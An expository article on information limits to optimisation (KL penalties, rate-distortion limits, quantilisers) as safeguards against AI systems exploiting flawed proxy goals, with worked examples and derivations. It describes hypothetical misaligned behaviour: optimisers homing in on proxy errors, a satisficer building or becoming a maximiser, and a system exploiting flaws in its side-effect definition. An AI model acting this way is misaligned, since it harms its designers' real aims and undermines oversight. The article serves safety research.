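# Information limits on optimisation and the exploitation of proxy goals

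## Proxy goals, base distributions and measures of information

An information limit on optimisation caps how far an optimiser's behaviour may depart from some ordinary or trusted pattern, usually measured in bits. An optimiser here means any process that picks among options by their scores, such as a firm choosing a supplier, a search algorithm or a machine-learning system in training. Researchers have proposed such limits because the score is seldom an exact measure of what the optimiser's designers want. When the score is only roughly right, a process that pushes it as high as possible tends to pick the options where the score is most wrong. A process that may move only a few bits away from ordinary behaviour is less able to reach those options.

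The proposals cap different quantities and start from different kinds of ordinary behaviour. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions. Developers of language models commonly subtract a penalty when training moves a model's behaviour away from that of an earlier version.

### Why maximising a proxy selects its errors

IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code. Programmers who write more code may well be getting more done, so a line count is some evidence of productivity. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse* notes that the count becomes weaker evidence once pay depends on it, because long-winded code raises the count without improving the product.

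This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

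Part of the mechanism works without any cheating, as auctions show. Suppose an item is worth $10 to everybody, and each bidder bids that value plus a random error. Each bidder is as likely to bid $2 too much as $2 too little, so individual bids are unbiased, but the winning bid is biased upwards because the winner probably overestimated the value. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, found the same effect wherever an analyst ranks options by estimated value. In their illustration, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth exactly zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 1,000 such options the highest estimate would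 average about 3.2, so a wider search makes the disappointment worse. Real differences between the options reduce it. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The original table gave 0.22 for the first of these.

So far, only the forecast has been wrong. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimiser has not made a bad decision, and that the mistake is taking the winning estimate at face value. If the noise is the same for every option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

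Choosing the action with the highest estimated value goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. In an example from LessWrong's entry, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and its estimates of them have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, but about nine times in ten the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions, and the agent loses $20 when it could have had $10. This happens because the high estimates come mostly from the actions the agent understands least. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "Goodhart's curse" for the general case, in which an agent maximising an approximation to its designers' values homes in on the places where the approximation is too high.

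Smith and Winkler recommend a standard remedy, Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate back towards a prior expectation, and pulls harder the noisier the estimate. An agent that knew about the $100 standard deviation would discount the five wild estimates almost entirely. But this only works if the agent knows how noisy the estimates are. According to LessWrong's entry, if the prior or the error estimates are wrong somewhere, a wide enough search will find that place too. This is the best reason to want a safeguard that doesn't require knowing where the errors are, and information limits are an attempt at one.

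Not every imperfect proxy is dangerous, though. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players who are, on average, less good than their height would suggest.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can measure.
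- Causal: somebody intervenes on the proxy and breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who alters the grades has taught nobody anything.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the choice of proxy.

Selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal kinds, so they matter most here. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional kind unavoidable, but it can be fairly benign. If the goal and the noise are independent and normal with equal variance and zero mean, an option with a proxy score of 6 has an expected true value of 3, and one with a score of 8 has an expected true value of 4. Selecting for a higher proxy score therefore still raises the expected true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form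 of the law, in which further optimisation stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because nothing in ordinary experience reveals them. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that they occur only when an optimiser pushes far enough beyond typical outputs. That suggests defining "typical" and limiting how far the optimiser can move from it.

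### The common set-up

U denotes the proxy utility, the score the optimiser pursues, and V denotes the true utility, what the designer wants. For an action a, the proxy error is U(a) − V(a). When the error is a loss in true utility that the proxy does not measure, it is a hidden cost, which is never negative. An action can be a single move, a whole plan or a piece of text.

The base distribution, π₀, assigns a probability to each action and stands for ordinary behaviour. It might describe what people do in the same job, what a model produced before further training, or random draws from a list of candidate plans. The chosen distribution, π, describes what the optimiser ends up doing. An unrestricted maximiser puts all of π on whichever action has the highest U. A limited optimiser instead solves this problem:

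maximise the average of U under π, subject to D(π, π₀) ≤ B

Here D is some measure of departure from π₀, and B is the information budget. If B is zero, the optimiser can only copy π₀. The limit has no effect once B is large enough, and the optimiser is then a maximiser again.

The advantage is that the designer need not know which actions have hidden harms. The designer only needs grounds for thinking that π₀ seldom causes large ones, and a D for which a small departure from π₀ cannot make them much more likely. But the limit depends on probabilities and not on true value, so an excellent action that is rare under π₀ is as hard to reach as an equally rare disastrous one. Staying near π₀ also gives no protection if π₀ is itself unsafe.

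### Optimisation measured in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way of counting optimisation in bits in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs two ingredients: a preference ordering over outcomes, and a measure on the space of outcomes, which in a finite space can be a simple count. Take the outcome that the process achieved. Add up the share of the space that ranks at least as high, then take the base-2 logarithm of one over that share:

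bits of optimisation = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top 1/1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least that good. *How to measure optimisation power* gives a one-in-a-million result as 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Yudkowsky chose a logarithm because the raw improbabilities soon become unmanageable. For example, randomly shuffling a book's letters until they made a play as good as Shakespeare's would take far more than a trillion tries.

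*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the measure ranks outcomes and discards magnitudes, so the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The obvious repair is to calculate what share of the default expected utility above the worst case comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. However, adding a terrible outcome that never happens can then drive the result towards zero bits. The calculation also leaves out effort, so pressing a button that delivers paradise registers vastly more optimisation than pressing one that delivers a taco, even though both are equally easy to press.

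The most important objection for information limits is that the number of bits depends on the choice of default distribution. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the measurement depends on what one assumes would have happened anyway. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default is the entire problem. This should trouble anyone who wants an objective measure of intelligence. It matters less for a safety limit, where the designer picks π₀ deliberately and wants to know the distance from that distribution, but the designer still faces the difficulty of choosing π₀.

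### Five measures of information

Yudkowsky's figure applies to a single outcome, but a budget has to apply to a whole distribution, and it can be measured in several ways. For example, suppose a courier can drive four routes, A, B, C and D. Under π₀, the courier takes each with probability 1/4. After some optimisation for speed, the probabilities under π are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify which action occurred, so it measures how spread out a distribution is.

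H(π) = Σ π(a) log₂(1/π(a))

The entropy of π₀ is 4 × (1/4 × 2) = 2 bits, and the entropy of π is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one random quantity gives about another. For an action A and a situation S, it is the entropy of A minus the entropy of A that remains once S is known.

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A given S)

Suppose the weather is dry or wet equally often, and a second courier chooses evenly between routes A and B when it is dry and between C and D when it is wet. Each route has an overall probability of 1/4, so the entropy of the courier's choice, H(A), is 2 bits. Given the weather, 1 bit remains, so the mutual information between the weather and the choice is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

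The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, π and π₀, over the same actions. It is the average of log(π/π₀) under π.

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log₂(π(a)/π₀(a))

The first courier's ratios are 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, with base-2 logarithms 1, 0, −1 and −1. The average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 0.25 bits.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and the same divergence is 0.17 nats. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the divergence. If π can take an action that has zero probability under π₀, the divergence is infinite. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the action distribution in each situation from the action distribution averaged over all situations.

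The maximum density ratio is the largest factor by which any action is more likely under π than under π₀. Its base-2 logarithm is a budget in bits.

R(π, π₀) = max π(a)/π₀(a)

The largest of the first courier's four ratios is 2, on route A.
log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The chi-squared divergence is the average, under π₀, of the squared ratio, minus one. It is a plain number with no unit of bits.

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(a) (π(a)/π₀(a))² − 1

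The squared ratios are 4, 1, 1/4 and 1/4.
Their average is 5.5/4 = 1.375, and subtracting one leaves 0.375.

All three measures of departure are small for the courier, but they differ more when the action in question is rare. Suppose π₀ takes some action one time in a million, π takes it one time in a hundred, and π divides the rest of its probability among the other actions in the same proportions as π₀.

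| Measure of departure | Courier's routes | Rare action, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.25 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Maximum density ratio | 2 (1 bit) | 10,000 (13.3 bits) |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.375 | about 100 |

The second change has the smaller KL divergence, even though it makes one action ten thousand times more likely. KL divergence weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by how often π takes the action, so a large increase in an action's probability adds little if the action remains rare. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratios, so the change has a clear effect on it. The maximum density ratio depends only on the action with the largest ratio.

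The three measures always satisfy KL(π‖π₀) ≤ log₂(1 + χ²) ≤ log₂ R, because 1 + χ² is the average of the density ratio under π. The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, and the second because an average cannot exceed the maximum. A cap on the density ratio therefore caps the other two measures as well, while a cap on KL divergence barely limits the density ratio of rare actions. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a rare action can do.

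### Mild optimisation, and why a satisficer does not supply it

These limits are meant to achieve what is usually called mild or soft optimisation. A page from the online reference work Arbital, now on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI system tasked with painting one car pink. A mild optimiser would stop after painting one car, while a maximiser would keep working because it could always raise its score slightly. Mild optimisation would also reduce the demands on other safeguards, because a system that minimises its side effects as hard as it can will exploit any flaw in the definition of a side effect.

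In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) made mild optimisation one of eight topics in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They imagined a system told to make just 1,000 paperclips that uses every resource it can get to make sure it has made 1,000. They wanted systems that achieve their goals pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough without being as clever as possible. They noted that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked capability, and expected this to change. Makeshift versions of mild optimisation already existed, such as stopping a training run early to avoid overfitting, or restricting how deeply a computer opponent in a game may search. But the field lacked a way to measure optimisation, which it needed in order to penalise an excess of it,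 and a budget in bits is one candidate.

An older candidate is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term from the 1950s for accepting any option that meets a threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it for AI agents in 2014. One way to implement it is to cap the utility function so that the agent scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This fails, as the Alignment Forum page explains, because the agent still maximises its expected score. It prefers a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to a 0.999 chance, and it may always be able to use more resources to raise the chance slightly.

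Putting the threshold on the expected score works better. An agent that accepts any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95 can choose a mild policy, but it can also choose an extreme one that achieves 0.99999999. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent probability. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet the requirement. Satisficing works if the search finds easy strategies before extreme ones, but nothing in the rule ensures that it will, a flaw Bostrom acknowledged.

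A capable satisficer could also meet its threshold by building a maximiser, or by turning itself into one. The title of Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post, "Satisficers want to become maximisers", makes this point; the post is listed in LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* index. The Arbital text distinguishes consistency from stability here. A satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing, but it can also approve of a maximiser's, so its behaviour is not guaranteed to stay mild.

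A threshold sets a minimum value for U, but it doesn't limit how much probability π can put on a single action above that minimum, however unlikely the action is under π₀. An information budget limits this concentration of probability.

### A running example

Suppose an optimiser chooses among 1,024 plans, and π₀ gives each a probability of 1/1,024. One faulty plan has the highest proxy score but causes a loss of 1,000 units of true utility, which the proxy score leaves out. The other 1,023 are harmless, and for them U and V agree. The optimiser sees only U, and the designer does not know which plan is faulty.

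Choosing the top plan out of 1,024 is 10 bits of optimisation on Yudkowsky's measure. A π that always chooses this plan has a KL divergence from π₀ of 10 bits, a maximum density ratio of 1,024 (also 10 bits) and a chi-squared divergence of 1,023. A satisficer that accepts anything in the top half of the ranking might pick a harmless plan, but its rule also allows it to pick the faulty one every time.

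An agent that draws from the base distribution picks the faulty plan once in 1,024 draws, so its average loss is 1,000/1,024, or about 1, compared with 1,000 for a maximiser.

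## Rate-distortion theory as a model of decisions

One way to limit the information an agent uses is to cap the mutual information between the situation it faces and the action it takes. The mathematics comes from data compression, where Claude Shannon worked out how accurately a receiver can reconstruct a signal from fewer bits than an exact copy requires. Economists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers later used it to describe agents that cannot process everything they observe. The theory gives exact results about how such agents behave, but nobody developed it to restrain a capable agent with a faulty goal, and whether it can do so is a separate question.

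### Compressing a signal with errors

Suppose a weather station records "dry" or "wet" every hour. Both are equally likely, and each hour is independent of the last. An exact record takes one bit per reading. If the line to the receiver carries only one bit for every three readings, some errors are unavoidable.

The station could send the first of every three readings and leave the receiver to guess the other two. Each guess is wrong half the time, so a third of all readings are wrong. With the same number of bits, the station can do better by sending the most common value among the three, which the receiver records three times. All three readings agree in two of the eight possible patterns, and exactly one differs in the other six, so the share of wrong readings falls to 6/8 × 1/3 = 1/4.

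Shannon's theory gives the limit for every possible scheme. The rate is the number of bits per item, and the distortion is the average loss from imperfect reconstruction, which for the weather station is the share of wrong readings. If X is the original signal and Y the reconstruction, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the smallest I(X; Y) over all ways of producing Y from X with average distortion at most D

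By coding long blocks of readings together, an engineer can get as close to this rate as desired, and no code can beat it. For the weather station the function is

R(D) = 1 − D log₂(1/D) − (1 − D) log₂(1/(1 − D))

for any D up to 1/2. At a third of a bit per reading, the lowest possible error rate is about 17 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the majority scheme. At zero bits, half the readings are wrong.

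### From code words to actions

The same problem describes a decision if a situation takes the place of the signal, an action takes the place of the reconstruction, and lost utility takes the place of distortion. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, treat an agent in this way, as a channel of limited capacity from observations to actions. The agent chooses π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s, to maximise

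average U − (1/β) I(S; A)

Here β is a positive number, and 1/β is the utility subtracted for each nat of information, so the penalty shrinks as β grows. Applying this penalty produces the same trade-off between utility and information as capping the information.

The solution takes three steps. The first is to rewrite the mutual information. Let q be any distribution over actions that does not depend on the situation, and let π̄ be the agent's own distribution over actions, averaged over all situations. Then

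average over situations of KL(π(·|s)‖q) = I(S; A) + KL(π̄‖q)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the left-hand side is smallest when q equals π̄, where it equals the mutual information. The agent can therefore choose both π and q to maximise the average of U minus (1/β) times the left-hand side.

The second step holds q fixed and looks at one situation. At the best π, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. That requires the quantity

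U(s, a) − (1/β) log(π(a|s)/q(a))

to be the same for every action that the agent uses. Rearranging gives the exponential choice rule:

π(a|s) = q(a) exp(βU(s, a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithms are natural. Each extra unit of utility multiplies an action's odds by e^β. The distribution q acts as a prior, the agent's default before it observes the situation.

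The third step holds π fixed and chooses q. The identity from the first step already contains the answer, because the cost is lowest when q = π̄:

q(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s)

where p(s) is the probability of situation s. The optimal prior is therefore the agent's own average behaviour.

Each of the last two equations depends on the result of the other. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published the standard method for solving them in 1972. It starts with any q that gives every action some probability, because an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero in every later round. Each round calculates π from the exponential rule and then replaces q with the average of π. The iteration converges to the maximum, but every round has to evaluate the utility of every action in every situation, which takes a lot of computation in large problems.

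### A case with two tasks

Genewein and Braun illustrate the solution with two equally likely tasks and four actions. Two actions are specialists, each perfect for one task and worthless for the other, and a third is a compromise.

| Action | Utility in task 1 | Utility in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 1 | 0 |
| Second specialist | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

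They report the solutions for β = 100 and β = 1. The same equations give the middle row below.

| β | Price of one nat | Behaviour | Average utility | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | The right specialist every time | 1 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.33 | The right specialist 95% of the time, the wrong one 5% | 0.95 | 0.72 bits |
| 1 | 1 | The compromise every time | 0.7 | 0 bits |

In the middle row, the right specialist's advantage of one unit multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20, giving the 95 to 5 split. The iteration converges slowly. If q starts with 25 per cent on each action, the compromise has 27 per cent after one round, 23 after two and 19 after three, and its share then shrinks towards zero. The useless action falls much faster, to 3 per cent after one round and 0.3 per cent after two.

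As the penalty on information rises, the agent first picks the wrong specialist more often. Then, at a penalty of about 0.55 per nat, it switches abruptly and entirely to the compromise, and the mutual information drops from about 0.4 bits to zero. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, because the agent's choice already doesn't depend on the task.

Genewein and Braun read this as a theory of abstraction, in which an agent with little capacity treats different situations as if they were the same. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop that observes which of 13 items a customer has bought and recommends another. The best match for that item is worth 3 units, the bestseller in its category 2.2, and the bestseller in its wider department 1.6. If all 13 purchases are equally common,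 always recommending the best match takes about 3.7 bits, the category bestseller 2.0, and the department bestseller 1.0. A shop limited to one bit can still tell electronics from food, which is enough to earn more than half of the maximum.

### Free energy and the cost of deliberation

The exponential rule also works when somebody fixes the prior in advance. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun built a theory of limited rationality on this version in papers of 2011 and 2013. Their agent begins with a default distribution π₀ and moves to a new distribution π after deliberating. It maximises

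average U under π − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀)

They call this quantity a free energy difference because thermodynamics has an expression of the same form with the opposite sign. When β is very large, the agent is an ordinary maximiser, and as β approaches zero, its policy approaches π₀.

Why should deliberation cost a KL divergence and not something else? Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, starts from three assumptions about the cost of making an event happen:

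- The cost varies continuously with the event's probability.
- Bringing the event about in two stages costs the same as doing it in one.
- Less probable events cost more.

Only a logarithmic cost satisfies all three assumptions. Making a 1-in-1,024 event happen therefore costs ten times as much as making a 1-in-2 event happen. Ortega then treats deliberation as an event that changes the probabilities of the various choices. Its cost is the average cost of the individual choices plus 1/β times the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities. Ortega gets the free energy formula by replacing the costs of the individual choices with utilities of the opposite sign. This replacement is an interpretation and does not follow from the three assumptions. The assumptions suit an agent that searches by trial and error better than one that can calculate the best action directly.

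Genewein and colleagues, following 2014 work by Braun and Ortega, relate the KL divergence to the number of candidate actions a trial-and-error agent has to draw. The agent draws a candidate from π₀, accepts it with probability exp(β(U − T)), and draws again after a rejection. Here T is a target at least as high as the best available utility. The accepted actions follow the exponential rule exactly, and the average number of draws is at least 2 to the power of the KL divergence in bits. In the running example, always choosing one particular plan out of 1,024 is a divergence of 10 bits, so it takes at least 1,024 draws on average. A low β describes an agent that can make only a few draws.

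Braun and Ortega also connected the theory in 2014 with ε-optimality, a standard under which an agent accepts any result within ε of the best. A bound of this kind is easy to derive. The agent could always take the best action, a*, at an information cost of (1/β) log(1/π₀(a*)). The policy it actually prefers must do at least as well once costs are counted, so its average utility falls short of the maximum by no more than

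ε = (1/β) log(1/π₀(a*))

For one plan out of 1,024, the natural logarithm is 6.93, so an agent with β = 100 comes within 0.07 of the maximum of U. But this closeness gives no more protection than a satisficer's threshold does.

When the agent also picks its own prior, the model is what economists call rational inattention, a theory Christopher Sims developed in the 2000s. For example, a shopkeeper with little attention to spare might follow the prices of a few important supplies closely and ignore the rest. Dilip Arumugam, Benjamin Van Roy and colleagues have applied rate-distortion theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent must decide what to learn as well as what to do. When its capacity is small, it aims for a policy that is good enough and learns only what that policy requires.

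### Information limits of control

Observation also limits how far an agent can bring a system under control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound of this kind in 2000. They measure control by how much it reduces the entropy of a system's state, since a controller that holds a system steady leaves little uncertainty about where the system will be. An open-loop controller acts without observing the state, like a hand brake. A closed-loop controller observes first. If X is the initial state and C is the controller's choice, then

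ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, maximum) + I(X; C)

Each bit of observation can therefore reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than the best blind controller could.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and a controller that can either flip the state or leave it alone. A controller that can't observe the state can't reduce the entropy, because both states are still equally likely after a flip. A controller that observes the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends in state 0. It has used one bit of observation to remove one bit of entropy, which is the most the bound allows.

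The proof considers each action of the closed-loop controller separately. Among the cases in which it takes action c, it does what a blind controller would do that always took c, except that it starts from the states in which c was the choice. In those cases it can reduce the entropy by no more than the blind maximum. Averaging over actions gives

H(final state given C) ≥ H(X given C) − ΔH(open, maximum)

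The bound follows because the final state's entropy is at least as large as its entropy given C, and H(X) − H(X given C) is the mutual information. The argument compares the controller with blind controllers that start from many different distributions over states, so the definition in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* takes the blind maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the system's actual one.

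The bound matters most when every available action makes the system less predictable. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow at each step. If even the best action doubles the uncertainty, a controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop it from growing. But some actions reduce entropy without any observation. A press that flattens every can needs no information about each can's original shape. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the final state is good, so a controller can score just as well by reliably producing a disaster.

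John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the mathematics of agents, asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can add. He measured optimisation by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about on demand. If the agent receives a goal at random, the number of bits of optimisation is the mutual information between that goal and the outcome. Wentworth conjectured that observing one more bit could add at most one bit of optimisation.

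The conjecture is false, as a password lock shows. Suppose an agent can set a million bits of the world to anything it likes, but only if it also enters a random 50-bit password. An agent that has to guess the password succeeds about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so it achieves about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that has seen the password achieves a million bits, a gain of 20,000 bits for each bit observed.

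Observing even a single bit can have a large effect. Suppose an agent submits a 100-bit number, which takes effect only if it is odd when a hidden coin lands heads, or even when it lands tails. If the agent can't see the coin, its number takes effect half the time, and it achieves about 50 bits. If it can see the coin, it can use the last bit to satisfy the rule and the other 99 to pursue its goal.

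Both examples are consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's bound, which applies to a different quantity: how much a controller reduces uncertainty about the final state. Their maximum for a blind controller is also taken over a range of starting distributions, including those in which the password is certain.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) models what an agent must know, besides the password, to benefit from a lock. Its world is a string of bits that changes by a reversible rule, since the laws of physics don't destroy information at the microscopic level. A simple lock in this world compares two bits and swaps two others if they match. It takes three logic gates and uses up two specially prepared bits, so it can't run again without fresh ones. Each gate needs the addresses of three bits. In a string of 1,024 bits, an address is 10 bits long, so writing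 out the lock takes 90 bits, far more than the one bit it delivers. In that sense, the agent's control depends on much more than the password. But a regular rule can have a short description, and an agent may know the rules long before anyone limits its observations, so that limit doesn't cap the size of its effects.

### The zero-rate objection

In all these models, the limit is one the agent already has. Sims's shopkeeper can't attend to everything, and Ortega and Braun's agent can't search forever. To use a rate limit as a safeguard, a designer would have to impose it on an agent that could do more, and hope that it stopped the agent from exploiting the errors in its proxy.

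In the running example, limiting the information rate does not stop the optimiser from exploiting the proxy. Suppose the optimiser meets many different situations and chooses among the same 1,024 plans in each, and the faulty plan always has the highest proxy score. If the optimiser picks that plan every time, the mutual information between situation and action is zero. It gets the highest possible U with no information penalty, so no value of β changes its choice, and neither does any cap on the rate, even a cap of zero bits. It loses 1,000 units of true utility each time, just as an unrestricted maximiser does.

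A rate limit restricts how much an agent's actions depend on the situation, but not how extreme they are. This follows from the third step of the derivation, in which the optimal prior is the agent's own average behaviour, so the limit applies only to departures from that average. In the limiting case that Genewein and colleagues describe, where β approaches zero, the agent gives the same response in every situation, but it is still the response with the highest expected utility.

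A tighter limit can even do harm. Suppose the compromise action in the two-task example causes a hidden loss of 1,000. At β = 100 the agent always uses the right specialist and avoids the loss, but at β = 1 it always chooses the compromise and incurs it. A tighter limit favours actions that score fairly well on every task, so if one of those actions is faulty, reducing the agent's capacity can make the damage certain.

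Fixing the prior removes this problem. If the designer sets q to a trusted π₀ and doesn't let the optimiser change it, the cost is

I(S; A) + KL(π̄‖π₀)

The first term penalises responding to the situation, as before. The second, which a rate limit omits, penalises moving average behaviour away from π₀. For an optimiser that always picks the faulty plan, the first term is still zero but the second is 10 bits.

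Suppose the other 1,023 plans all have the same proxy score and the faulty plan's score is higher by g. Under a fixed uniform π₀, the exponential rule gives the faulty plan odds of e^(βg) to 1,023.

| βg | Chance of the faulty plan, prior free to adapt | Chance of the faulty plan, prior fixed at π₀ | Average loss, prior fixed at π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.27% | 2.7 |
| 7 | 100% | 52% | 517 |
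| 10 | 100% | 96% | 956 |

With a fixed prior, lowering β reduces the loss towards 1, as a designer would want. An agent drawing from π₀ would have a loss of 1. Developers who train language models with a KL penalty rely on the same exponential rule with a fixed prior.

The protection is still modest unless the cap is small. A cap of one bit on the KL divergence allows the faulty plan a probability of about 16 per cent, which gives an average loss of about 164. A cap on the average divergence can protect less than a cap that applies in each situation. If there are ten equally common situations and the average divergence may not exceed one bit, the optimiser can use all 10 bits in one situation. It would then follow π₀ in the other nine and always choose the faulty plan in that one.

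A single π₀ for all situations also penalises the agent for responding sensibly to its situation. The courier who takes routes A and B in dry weather and C and D in wet weather diverges by one bit from a uniform choice among the four, although a trusted human driver might do the same. The designer can avoid penalising ordinary responses to the weather by using a separate base distribution for each situation, but this requires knowing what ordinary behaviour looks like in every situation, including rare ones.

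Finally, the designer must not update π₀ from the optimiser's own behaviour. The Arimoto–Blahut method does this at each round, replacing the prior with the agent's latest average, and it ends at the free-to-adapt column of the table. With βg = 1, each replacement multiplies the faulty plan's odds by e (about 2.7). The plan starts with a chance of 0.27 per cent, and if the designer updates π₀ after every round, the optimiser chooses it more often than not by the seventh round.

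## Quantilisers: sampling from the best fraction of ordinary actions

After fixing the base distribution π₀, a designer must still choose which measure of departure from it to cap. KL divergence is an average, so an optimiser can make one rare action common while staying within a small KL limit. A quantiliser limits each action separately, so that none becomes more than a set number of times as likely as it is under π₀. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2015 and published the main theorems in a workshop paper the next year.

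*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, opens with the example of a firm that wants software to make money on the stock market. A maximiser would take any action that raised its expected profit, even one that caused a market crash, because its score doesn't account for crashes. A quantiliser could instead rank the actions human traders take by expected profit and pick at random from the best tenth. It would usually earn more than a typical trader, and it would seldom do anything that traders almost never do.

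The best tenth here means a tenth of the probability under π₀, not a tenth of the list of actions. For a fraction q, let the threshold be the score at which the best q of the probability ends. Then

- π(a) = π₀(a)/q if U(a) is above the threshold
- π(a) = the remaining probability if U(a) is at the threshold
- π(a) = 0 if U(a) is below the threshold

If several actions tie at the threshold, they can share the remainder in proportion to their base probabilities, as in the definition from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

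Suppose the courier's four routes are equally likely under π₀, and A is the fastest, followed by B, C and D. With q = 3/8, the courier takes route A with probability (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3. Route B is at the threshold and gets the remaining 1/3, so the courier never takes C or D. With q = 1 the courier follows π₀, and with q at 1/4 or below the courier always takes route A. In general, a small enough q turns a quantiliser into a maximiser over the actions that π₀ allows, and an action with zero probability under π₀ has zero probability for every q.

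### The guarantee

For every action a, π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q, so no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Above the threshold, π(a) equals π₀(a)/q, and below it, π(a) is zero. An action at the threshold gets only the probability that remains after the better actions have been assigned theirs. This is at most π₀(a)/q because the actions at or above the threshold have a total base probability of at least q.

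Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a. Hidden costs are never negative, so

average c under π = Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × average c under π₀

A quantiliser that picks from the best tenth therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the best hundredth has at most 100 times. This holds whichever actions have the hidden cost. If the expected hidden cost under π₀ is at most k, the quantiliser's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q.

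The maximum density ratio is 1/q, so the budget is log₂(1/q) bits. In the running example, q = 1/16 gives a budget of 4 bits, and the quantiliser picks uniformly at random from the 64 plans with the highest proxy scores. The faulty plan is one of them, so it is chosen with probability 1/64 and the expected loss is 1,000/64, or about 15.6. This is exactly 16 times the expected loss under π₀. If the 4-bit cap applied to the KL divergence instead, an optimiser could choose the faulty plan about half the time, for an expected loss of about 500.

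To see what the quantiliser gains in return, suppose the proxy scores of the 1,024 plans are evenly spaced from 0 to 100.

| q | Budget | Plans in the pool | Average proxy utility | Average hidden loss | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1,024 | 50.0 | 1.0 | 49.0 |
| 1/4 | 2 bits | 256 | 87.5 | 3.9 | 83.6 |
| 1/8 | 3 bits | 128 | 93.8 | 7.8 | 86.0 |
| 1/16 | 4 bits | 64 | 96.9 | 15.6 | 81.3 |
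| 1/64 | 6 bits | 16 | 99.3 | 62.5 | 36.8 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1 | 100.0 | 1,000.0 | −900.0 |

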